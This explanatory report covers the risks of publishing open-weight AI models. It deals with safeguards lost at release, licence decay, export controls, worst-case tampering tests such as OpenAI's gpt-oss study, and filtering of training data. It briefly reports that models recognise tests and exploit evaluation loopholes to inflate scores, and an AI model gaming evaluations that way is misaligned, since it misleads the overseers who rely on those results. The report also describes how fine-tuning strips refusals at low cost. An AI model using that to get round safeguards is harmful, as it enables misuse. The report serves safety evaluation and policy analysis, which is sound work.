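| Access rules and identity checks | The developer decides who may use the model | Lost: anyone with a copy can use it or pass it on |
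| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and look for abuse | Mostly lost: public reports and download counts remain |
| Account bans | The developer can shut out an abuser | Lost, though a company that hosts the model can ban its own customers |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | They run on the developer's servers | Users can switch them off |
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them when people find ways around them | Users can remove them |
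| Marks that identify AI-generated content | The developer can add them to every output | Users can leave them out or strip them |
| Patches | They reach every user at once | They reach only people who choose to install them |
| Rollback | The developer can restore an older version or switch the model off | Lost: ending downloads only slows the spread |
| Licence terms | The developer can enforce them by closing accounts | They may still bind users in law, but the developer can rarely see a breach |
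| Tracing where a model came from | Seldom necessary | Partly survives |
| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | Limits what the model knows | Survives better than refusals do, though users can retrain the model |
| Testing, outside audits and staged release | Available before and after launch | Survive as steps before publication |

The institute's safeguards researchers consider filtering the training data and auditing with full access to the model especially important. Both happen before the weights are published. The researchers also see some value in releasing filters alongside the weights. A determined user can easily disable these filters, but they can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and save other developers from building their own.

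### A flaw found after 30 days

Suppose a company releases a model that is much better at forging invoices than its tests suggested. Criminals use it to steal $10,000 a day, and the company discovers the problem after 30 days. These numbers are invented.

Suppose criminals exploit a flaw in a model, causing losses of $10,000 a day, and the company discovers it after 30 days. If the company hosts the model, it fixes the flaw that day, and the total loss is $300,000. If it has published the weights, it can post a corrected version, but the criminals have no reason to install it. They keep using the old one for its whole useful life, say 720 days, and the total loss is $7.2 million, 24 times as much.

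The company does not know in advance whether its tests have missed anything. Let *p* be the chance that they have, *h* the harm per day and *t* the number of days people can exploit the flaw. Then

expected loss = *p* × *h* × *t*

With a 10% chance of a missed flaw, the expected loss is $30,000 for the hosted model and $720,000 for the open-weight one. To reduce the open-weight model's expected loss to $30,000 through better testing alone, the company would have to cut the chance of a missed flaw to about 0.4%.

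The gap narrows if criminals move on to newer models. If misuse halves every 180 days, losses from the published weights total about $2.6 million over an unlimited period, roughly nine times the $283,000 lost in the first 30 days.

Openness might also help people find the flaw sooner. If independent researchers with the weights found it after ten days and warned companies about the forged invoices, losses might halve from then on. The total would be $3.65 million, still 12 times the original figure for the hosted model. Hosting also helps only if the hosting company notices the flaw, because a flaw that nobody finds does the same damage under both forms of release.

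### How uncertain assessment is

The uncertainty hardly matters for a small model that fails even easy tests of a dangerous skill. The argument is strongest for models close to a dangerous level of ability, where a small measurement error could change the decision. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model had made mass-casualty harm much easier, but he expects that to happen in time (*Responsibility follows control*, 2026).

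Risk assessment is also uncertain because risk can change while the model stays the same. Tse and colleagues point out that people can take published weights into hospitals, banks or unregulated personal projects, under different laws and with different tools attached. A developer can't test all of these uses, and many won't exist at release.

If some dangers appear only in wide use, a rule that literally required developers to settle every risk before publication would forbid every open release. In practice, a developer can learn from a period of hosted release and allow for the remaining doubt with a larger margin of safety. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models act at lower levels of measured capability than developers of hosted models, because hosted models have access limits and safeguards that reduce the risk.

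### Whether hosted models are much safer

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite as evidence of tampering used fine-tuning services for hosted models.

But the developer of a hosted model can keep trying to stop the misuse. Suppose the fix in the invoice example stops only 90% of it. The remaining 10% costs $1,000 a day for 690 days, which brings the total to $990,000. That is more than three times the original estimate, but still only about a seventh of the damage from the published weights.

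Theft could make a hosted model much like an open-weight one. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the flawed weights on the first day and spreads them as widely as a publisher would, the expected loss rises from $300,000 to $645,000. The expected loss from publication is still about 11 times as high, because publication makes it certain that the weights will spread widely. A company with very poor security would have less to gain from keeping its weights closed, but it would have good reason to improve its security because it can't yet know what its next model will be able to do.

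Employees may also misuse a model inside the company, possibly without the filters that customers face. This risk begins before release and exists under both forms of release, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other. However, there are few insiders, and their employer can log what they do.

Central control of hosted models can also harm honest users. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two hosted models, and both were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street Institute. They returned after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The R Street Institute complains that the episode showed the government had a "kill switch", which gave customers abroad a reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models.

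### Copies, updates and expensive hardware

Developers of ordinary software cannot recall their programs either, so they issue updates. Buytaert writes that Drupal's security team keeps privately reported vulnerabilities quiet while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. This works because site owners want the vulnerability gone, whereas someone misusing a model wants to keep the flaw. Publishing a fix may even show that person where to look.

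Updates to an open-weight model protect only the honest users who install them. A large share of applications are built on a few base models, so one uncorrected flaw can cause many related failures. Honest users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data.

A further objection is that the largest models need costly hardware, so publishing their weights gives little to an ordinary criminal. Tse and colleagues partly agree, and expect the added risk from frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

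Users don't have to own the hardware, though. On 27 July 2026, Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of input and $15 per million of output. Each company can filter requests and ban customers, so some control returns. But no company can set the rules for all of them, and a customer banned by one can try another.

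Expertise is also a weaker barrier than it appears, because once somebody removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, others can download it instead of doing the work themselves. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted about two million models on Hugging Face, many of them versions of other people's models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that others had repackaged each model stripped of its safeguards 2.4 times on average, so copies stayed available after the original disappeared.

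Developers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues expect that tampering will then take more effort but will always remain possible, because enough further training can undo any model's safeguards.

A developer can still reduce the harm by ending downloads and offering a safer replacement. The UK AI Security Institute thinks ending downloads slows the spread of a dangerous model, and a safer replacement helps make it obsolete. In the invoice example, these steps could shorten the 720 days or reduce the daily loss. They would have the least effect on people who already have the old version and prefer it.

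### Control by platforms and other intermediaries

Download sites, cloud providers and companies that build products can still refuse service after the developer loses control of a model, so the argument is weakest where it assumes that all control is lost. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

Platforms have removed models for years. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. One was a fine-tuned singing model, and staff justified its removal by citing a component its maker had used, whose licence prohibited political uses. The removal gave the licence some force. But the clause restricted political uses rather than dangerous ones, so the case also shows that this kind of control can restrict expression.

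A platform has to know where a modified model came from to apply the original terms to it. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model's ancestry. At least ten papers since 2024 have shown that weights keep traces of their origin through fine-tuning, merging (combining several models into one) and compression.

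Such traces could help a platform find copies of a dangerous model, though the UK AI Security Institute warns that people can evade these methods with some effort. False matches are also a danger, and *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as a worse failure than a missed match. Even a correct match only identifies the model's ancestor and doesn't show who misused the model.

### How long licence restrictions last

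Many developers release their models without restrictions on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences, which are incompatible with limits on use. Another 17.8% had customised licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate use policy.

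Some developers have changed their minds about licence clauses that restrict how a model may be used. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) notes that DeepSeek attached such clauses to its V3 model but released R1 under a permissive licence. These switches suggest that developers are unsure what the clauses achieve, partly because the clauses are not standardised.

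Where restrictions do exist, they are often no longer visible after somebody modifies the model. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They collected data on 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between models and their derivatives. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful or unethical use, through up to ten successive modifications such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

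The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. If *R* is that share after *n* steps, the decline is roughly

*R*(*n*) = 2^(−*n*/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 20% after three and 7% after five. The restriction might still apply in law, but someone looking at the model's page would not see it.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record was good enough to judge a model's restrictions. It could fall short because the model had no clear licence or because information was missing further up the chain. They defined the "governance horizon" as the point at which the record was good enough for fewer than 20% of models, and found it seven steps down the chain, where the figure was 9%.

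The name makes the first few steps sound safer than they are. Only 38% of models passed after one step, and over the next three steps the share was above half only some of the time. Anyone trying to check most of the models would therefore already have trouble with direct descendants of the original.

The main cause was that people uploaded modified models without stating the licence terms, and nothing carried the terms over automatically. Xu and colleagues compared this with PyPI, a library of Python software whose packages declare in machine-readable form which other packages they need. On PyPI, an index of how restrictive licences were fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps, then levelled off instead of heading towards zero.

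The researchers also simulated platform rules. When derivatives had to inherit the strictest licence among their parents, the horizon did not move until the platform enforced the rule on more than half of the models with unclear licences. Many of those models had no ancestor with a clear licence to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, the horizon moved from seven steps to about 20 on average, though the simulated results varied widely.

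These figures count models and don't measure how much people use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original, so most ordinary users never get near the seventh step. This is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal needs only one suitable copy. A criminal would also ignore a clearly stated licence restriction, so better licence records would mainly help platforms justify removals and honest companies follow the rules.

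### US export controls on published weights

The US export rules that stopped Anthropic's hosted models mostly do not apply to published weights. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Because this condition is about passing the weights on, a ban on harmful use would not obviously violate it, but a gated download that forbids sharing might.

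In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule imposing export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explained that the rule did not cover published weights, so many open-weight models would be exempt, depending on their licences. While the rule stood, a company could have exempted its weights by publishing them. The government later dropped the rule.

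In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the Trump White House, suggested that the United States opposed controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But by July 2026 both the American and Chinese governments had signalled that they planned to rein in open-weight models, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

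Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can work if applied "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place that many users have to pass through. Published weights make a poor chokepoint because anyone can copy them. Large data centres are a better candidate because they are expensive, few in number and hard to hide.

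Since 19 November 2026, a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" remote computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule responds mainly to worries about China obtaining advanced chips. It could make it harder for some foreign companies to run or adapt the largest open-weight models at scale, but it would not hinder an American fraudster or anyone using a model small enough for an ordinary computer.

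Export controls could also apply before publication, because the exemption covers only weights that are already public. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. A licensing rule might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

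### Responsibility after control is divided

Buytaert favours open weights and thinks the debate about them puts too much emphasis on the decision to publish. Open-weight release divides control among several parties, and Buytaert would hold each responsible for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for testing the model and deciding to release it. The website that distributes the weights would have to show where they came from and check that the files are safe. Companies that build products with the model would be responsible for what it can access and do, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

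Buytaert compares this to road safety. Carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers must pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Similarly, a company that connects a model to a publishing system can make sure a person approves before the model deletes any articles, whoever trained the model.

This division of responsibility suits accidents and ordinary products better than deliberate misuse. A criminal group that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines is the host, product builder and user at once. It can give the model any permissions it likes and keep no logs. The law can hold the group responsible only after the harm, and only if someone finds the group. The last chance for anyone else to prevent the harm may have been when the developer decided whether to publish the weights.

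Buytaert would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. For fraud and other common abuse, he would rely on the controls that remain after publication. A phishing gang could avoid those controls by running its own copy of the model instead of renting it from a careful host.

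## Testing a model as others could modify it

A phishing gang with its own copy of a model can retrain it as well as run it. To learn what the gang could do, a developer has to make and test altered versions before it releases the weights. This is called worst-case testing, in which a capable team tries to remove the model's safeguards and increase its dangerous abilities, then measures what the modified model can do.

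Ordinary evaluation tests a model as released. Publishers of open weights have often estimated harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call these refusal rates useful but point out that a determined attacker will modify the model. A refusal rate helps predict what an ordinary user will see, but it doesn't measure what the model can do once someone has trained the refusals away.

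### Why tests of the shipped model give only a lower bound

The shipped model is just one of the versions that people could make from its weights. If *C* is how well a version performs a dangerous task, and the testers include the shipped version among those they try, then

*C*(shipped version) ≤ *C*(best version the testers try) ≤ *C*(best version anyone could make)

In a hypothetical example, a shipped model solves 5 of 100 test tasks because it refuses most of them, and a fine-tuned copy solves 40. The score of 5 is accurate for the shipped model, but it is only a lower bound on what the weights make possible. An attacker with better data might reach 50, so 40 is also a lower bound, though a far more useful one. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving a tighter upper bound, but this is true only if the testers are at least as skilled and well equipped as any attacker.

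A developer needs to test more than one modified version of its model, because different people will change it in different ways. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. Because modified models circulate, the developer has to consider the most capable group that might share one.

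*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues write that merging or compressing models can also impair their safety, although research on resistance to tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning.

Specialists broadly agree that testing only the shipped version of a model is not enough. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. Tests that modify a model can also be informative about hosted models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks that alter a model with attacks that use only prompts. The success of some tampering attacks correlated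 with that of held-out prompt attacks, so altering a model can give warning of weaknesses to untried prompts.

### What OpenAI asked about gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company asked before publishing the models in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether publication would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

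Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who ran the study, assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not have trained a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

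OpenAI trained one version of the model to comply with unsafe requests. It refused almost nothing, and this kind of training could preserve the model's scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then trained a biology version that could browse the web and a cybersecurity version that worked in a computer terminal. It published only an outline of the training and did not release the altered models.

### The biology results

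The researchers used four main biology tests. They compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 with clever prompts.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
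|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that may not be in print | 80% | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; too close to the three open-weight models to separate |
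| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below o3; clearly above the open-weight models |

The Gryphon test shows how misleading an ordinary evaluation can be. The shipped model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the approximate expert baseline. Part of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and part from greater ability. Taking the most common of many answers to each question did not raise the scores further.

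SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

Zhang gives a slightly different figure for tacit knowledge, putting gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points below o3. The model card used the final version of gpt-oss and the study used a near-final one, so their numbers are not exactly comparable. By either figure, gpt-oss was close to o3 on that test.

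### The cybersecurity results

Fine-tuning made much less difference to the model's hacking ability. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on a separate set of professional-level challenges and on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together.

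The altered model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the altered model still scored below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the original model never having refused these tasks, which meant refusals were not hiding any ability. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

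Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set if it had 367 attempts at each challenge. An attacker working on a private machine to find flaws in public code might manage that many, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's live network probably could not.

### Outside review and the decision to publish

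METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered highly urgent. One of these six was to run further checks on ProtocolQA. It was the only one of the four biology tests on which no model had yet beaten the expert baseline, so METR thought its result was especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High.

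OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model, along with threat profiles and available safeguards. In the machine-learning conference version of the paper, Wallace et al. (2026) say the results led them to believe that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

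Much of the reassurance about biology rests on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had classed o3 as below High, so it could infer that a model no more capable than o3 was also below High. But the High classification depends on how much a model helps novices, and these tests measured how well the models themselves answered questions. OpenAI had also begun treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold may not have been far above o3. The cybersecurity conclusion had more room for error, because the altered model could not complete even the easy simulated networks unaided.

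The comparison with other open-weight models erred on the side of caution. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors' models, so it underestimated what attackers could already get from them and probably overstated what gpt-oss would add.

### What later releases repeated

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten heavily downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Some of the nine, such as DeepSeek-R1, came out before the gpt-oss study, and developers may run tests they do not report. Casper and colleagues also found no reports of such tests for the image and video models they checked, although people commonly use those models to make deepfakes.

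OpenAI's study showed that a company could do worst-case testing before release, but such testing had not become normal practice by April 2026. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for risks specific to open weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation", PE1 to PE4, and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

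Some developers have since described more careful release processes. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, say that testing under adversarial fine-tuning should be a necessary step before open-weight release, but their description of the GLM-5.3 process does not mention such a test.

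Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, recommends widening access in stages as the evidence allows. The company's account of how it assessed its Inkling models starts from the fact that they were not the most capable frontier models. A month later, its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered money for research on safeguards that would survive fine-tuning.

The gpt-oss results are also a poor guide to newer models. The UK AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model it had tested on cyber tasks. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted Anthropic model from February 2026. A developer publishing such a model cannot assume that fine-tuning will add as little capability as it did to gpt-oss.

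### The gap between a model with and without safeguards

How much an ordinary test misses depends partly on the model's size. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this across five versions of Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and five of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion), both open-weight model families.

They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two rates:

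*E* = *A* × *K*

Here *A* is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *K* is the share of openly dangerous requests the model complies with. The safety gap is *E* after safeguards are removed minus *E* before.

The Llama models' accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards hardly changed these scores, but it raised the share of dangerous requests the models complied with from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

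With 5% and 95% as illustrative values for both sizes, *E* rises from about 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model, a gap of 0.49, and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest, a gap of 0.77. An evaluator who tested only the original models would find them almost equally harmless, even though the larger one contains much more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that *E* stayed roughly constant with size while safeguards were in place, and that the gap widened with size in both families. One exception was the 70-billion-weight Llama model, which complied more often than the other Llama models even before anyone altered it.

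These numbers are rough indicators of danger. Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions would score 25%, so some of the accuracy is luck. A model may also know the answers to harmless questions and still give poor help with a weapon, in which case *E* exaggerates the risk. The models had fairly simple safeguards, so the gap might be smaller for models whose developers had tried to make safeguards hard to remove.

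The study also shows why testers should measure more than multiple-choice accuracy. One method of removing safeguards barely changed multiple-choice scores but typically made answers to harmless open-ended questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. The drop was smaller in larger models. Another method left answer quality almost unchanged. A tester who tried only the first method could wrongly conclude that attackers have to accept worse answers to make a model comply.

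Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap before training begins, when they can still change the model's size or invest more in safety.

### Audits with full access to the weights

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, while outsiders advised on the methods and helped run some of the tests. A full-access audit goes further by giving auditors the weights, so they can choose and make alterations themselves. They can also observe the model's internal states. An auditor limited to sending prompts can discover that a model refuses a request, but cannot directly test whether the refusal would persist after further training.

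Tse and colleagues consider this access necessary for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one will have it too. A company that hosts its model may object that each extra copy of the weights could leak. That objection is weaker for a company that plans to publish the weights a few weeks later, and auditors can reduce the risk of an early leak by working on the developer's own machines.

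Even with full access to a model, auditors cannot test it thoroughly without computing power, specialist data and enough time to train several versions. They also need the developer to wait for the results. If the developer has already announced a release date for the following week, the auditors may find a problem too late for the model to be retrained.

### What worst-case testers can miss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had better training tools than most criminals could obtain, but they acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete. Their cyber data contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The team also used fairly simple supporting software and did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A well-funded state might have done better in all these respects.

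Casper and colleagues note that even one type of fine-tuning can vary in its data, length and settings, and that testing every combination would take too much computing power. Safeguards that withstand some attacks can fail against others. Researchers also measure the effort behind an attack in different ways, such as training steps, computing power or hours of work, which makes companies' results hard to compare. Without agreed methods, a developer could choose tests that its safeguards happen to pass.

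Better tools can make published weights more capable long after testing ends. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning made a model perform well above its advertised level. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

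Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model after any material change to its training, architecture, tools or form of release. Testing after a model is published can still help to warn defenders and shape the next release.

Testing is also harder because models are increasingly able to recognise tests. Fine-tuning should help somewhat, because it rewards the model for succeeding, but a model that succeeds in training may still have abilities the testers have not found. Models also exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can inflate their scores. In the gpt-oss study, the model could have looked up solutions to the hacking puzzles online, so the researchers blocked the websites that contained them. They saw no cases of cheating.

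### Whether small developers can afford it

Requiring developers to repeat a full study like OpenAI's for every release would favour large companies and discourage small ones from publishing even harmless models. If the computing alone costs $1 million, it adds 0.5% to the budget of a model that cost $200 million to train, but 20% for a start-up whose model cost $5 million. Paying biologists and security experts would add more.

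Small developers can at least remove a model's refusals, since that costs much less than raising its abilities. The Safety Gap Toolkit is free and can alter models of up to about 300 billion weights on a single machine with eight H100 processors. *TamperBench* (2026) brings together tampering attacks, defences and standard ways of scoring the results, so each company doesn't have to build its own tests. These tools do not yet cover every important kind of tampering, and a small team still needs someone who can interpret the scores.

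Testing can also increase with the danger. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models that match the best closed ones would need standard tests, and those well below would need simpler tests. A start-up whose model fails easy biology questions even after its refusals have been removed has little reason to spend $1 million training the model further on specialist material for a test.

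*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers a way to set such requirements under the EU's rules. Regulators would weigh what an evaluation reveals against the burden it imposes, and prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective methods. For this to work, researchers would have to document the cost of their tests as well as the results. There is little agreement on which cheaper tests could replace expensive ones.

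The cost objection therefore supports shared testing facilities for small developers and lighter testing of weak models. It is much less persuasive for a model with strong biological or hacking abilities, because the size of the company that trained it does not limit what an attacker can spend on modifying it. If a small developer cannot afford to test such a model, it could offer the model as a hosted service while an outside laboratory or a government institute tests it.

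## Safeguards built into the weights

A developer that finds its model too dangerous when modified can host the model instead of releasing the weights, or try to make the weights less useful to an attacker. Filters and account bans operate on the developer's servers, so a published model has only the safeguards built into its weights.

### What makes a safeguard durable

A safeguard is useful for open-weight release only if removing it is much harder for an attacker than using the model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a safeguard durable if attackers cannot remove it by changing the weights, or find it much harder to do so.

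Suppose an attacker runs a large model on eight rented H100 processors at $4 an hour each, or $32 an hour in total. Removing a safeguard with $50 of computing would add less than two hours' rent to the attacker's costs. A safeguard that took $5 million to remove would stop nearly everyone. Sharing the modified model weakens even an expensive safeguard, because only the first person has to pay to remove it. If someone spends $50,000 removing a safeguard and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $50 a copy.

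There is also a limit to how durable a safeguard needs to be. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no attacker will spend a large share of the original training cost, since anyone who could afford that could train a model without safeguards.

Researchers usually measure durability in tokens or steps of fine-tuning. A step is one update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

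### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it to decline certain requests. A handful of fine-tuning steps can undo this.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal signals for dangerous text in a random direction while keeping its signals for other text intact. Researchers who develop unlearning methods often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack these methods, even the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

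In the third approach, the developer filters dangerous material out of the data before pre-training, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach the model the subject from scratch, which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without text related to biological threats.

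The filter had two stages. The first checked each pre-training document against a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. A small classifier then assessed the meaning of the rest and discarded those it judged dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, including a good deal of harmless science.

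O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that experts consider a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a format in which the options are never shown side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

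The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal signals.

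Filtered models can still use dangerous information given to them in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the same page, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the model might combine hundreds of papers. Human experts search better than novices, so a model that knows nothing about a field may also be bad at searching for information on it, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

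### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering works best on precise technical knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because facts about a pathogen come from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no special knowledge. If so, filtering could make a model worse at designing a biological weapon but would do little to prevent phishing, which mostly takes ordinary good writing. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

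O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores.

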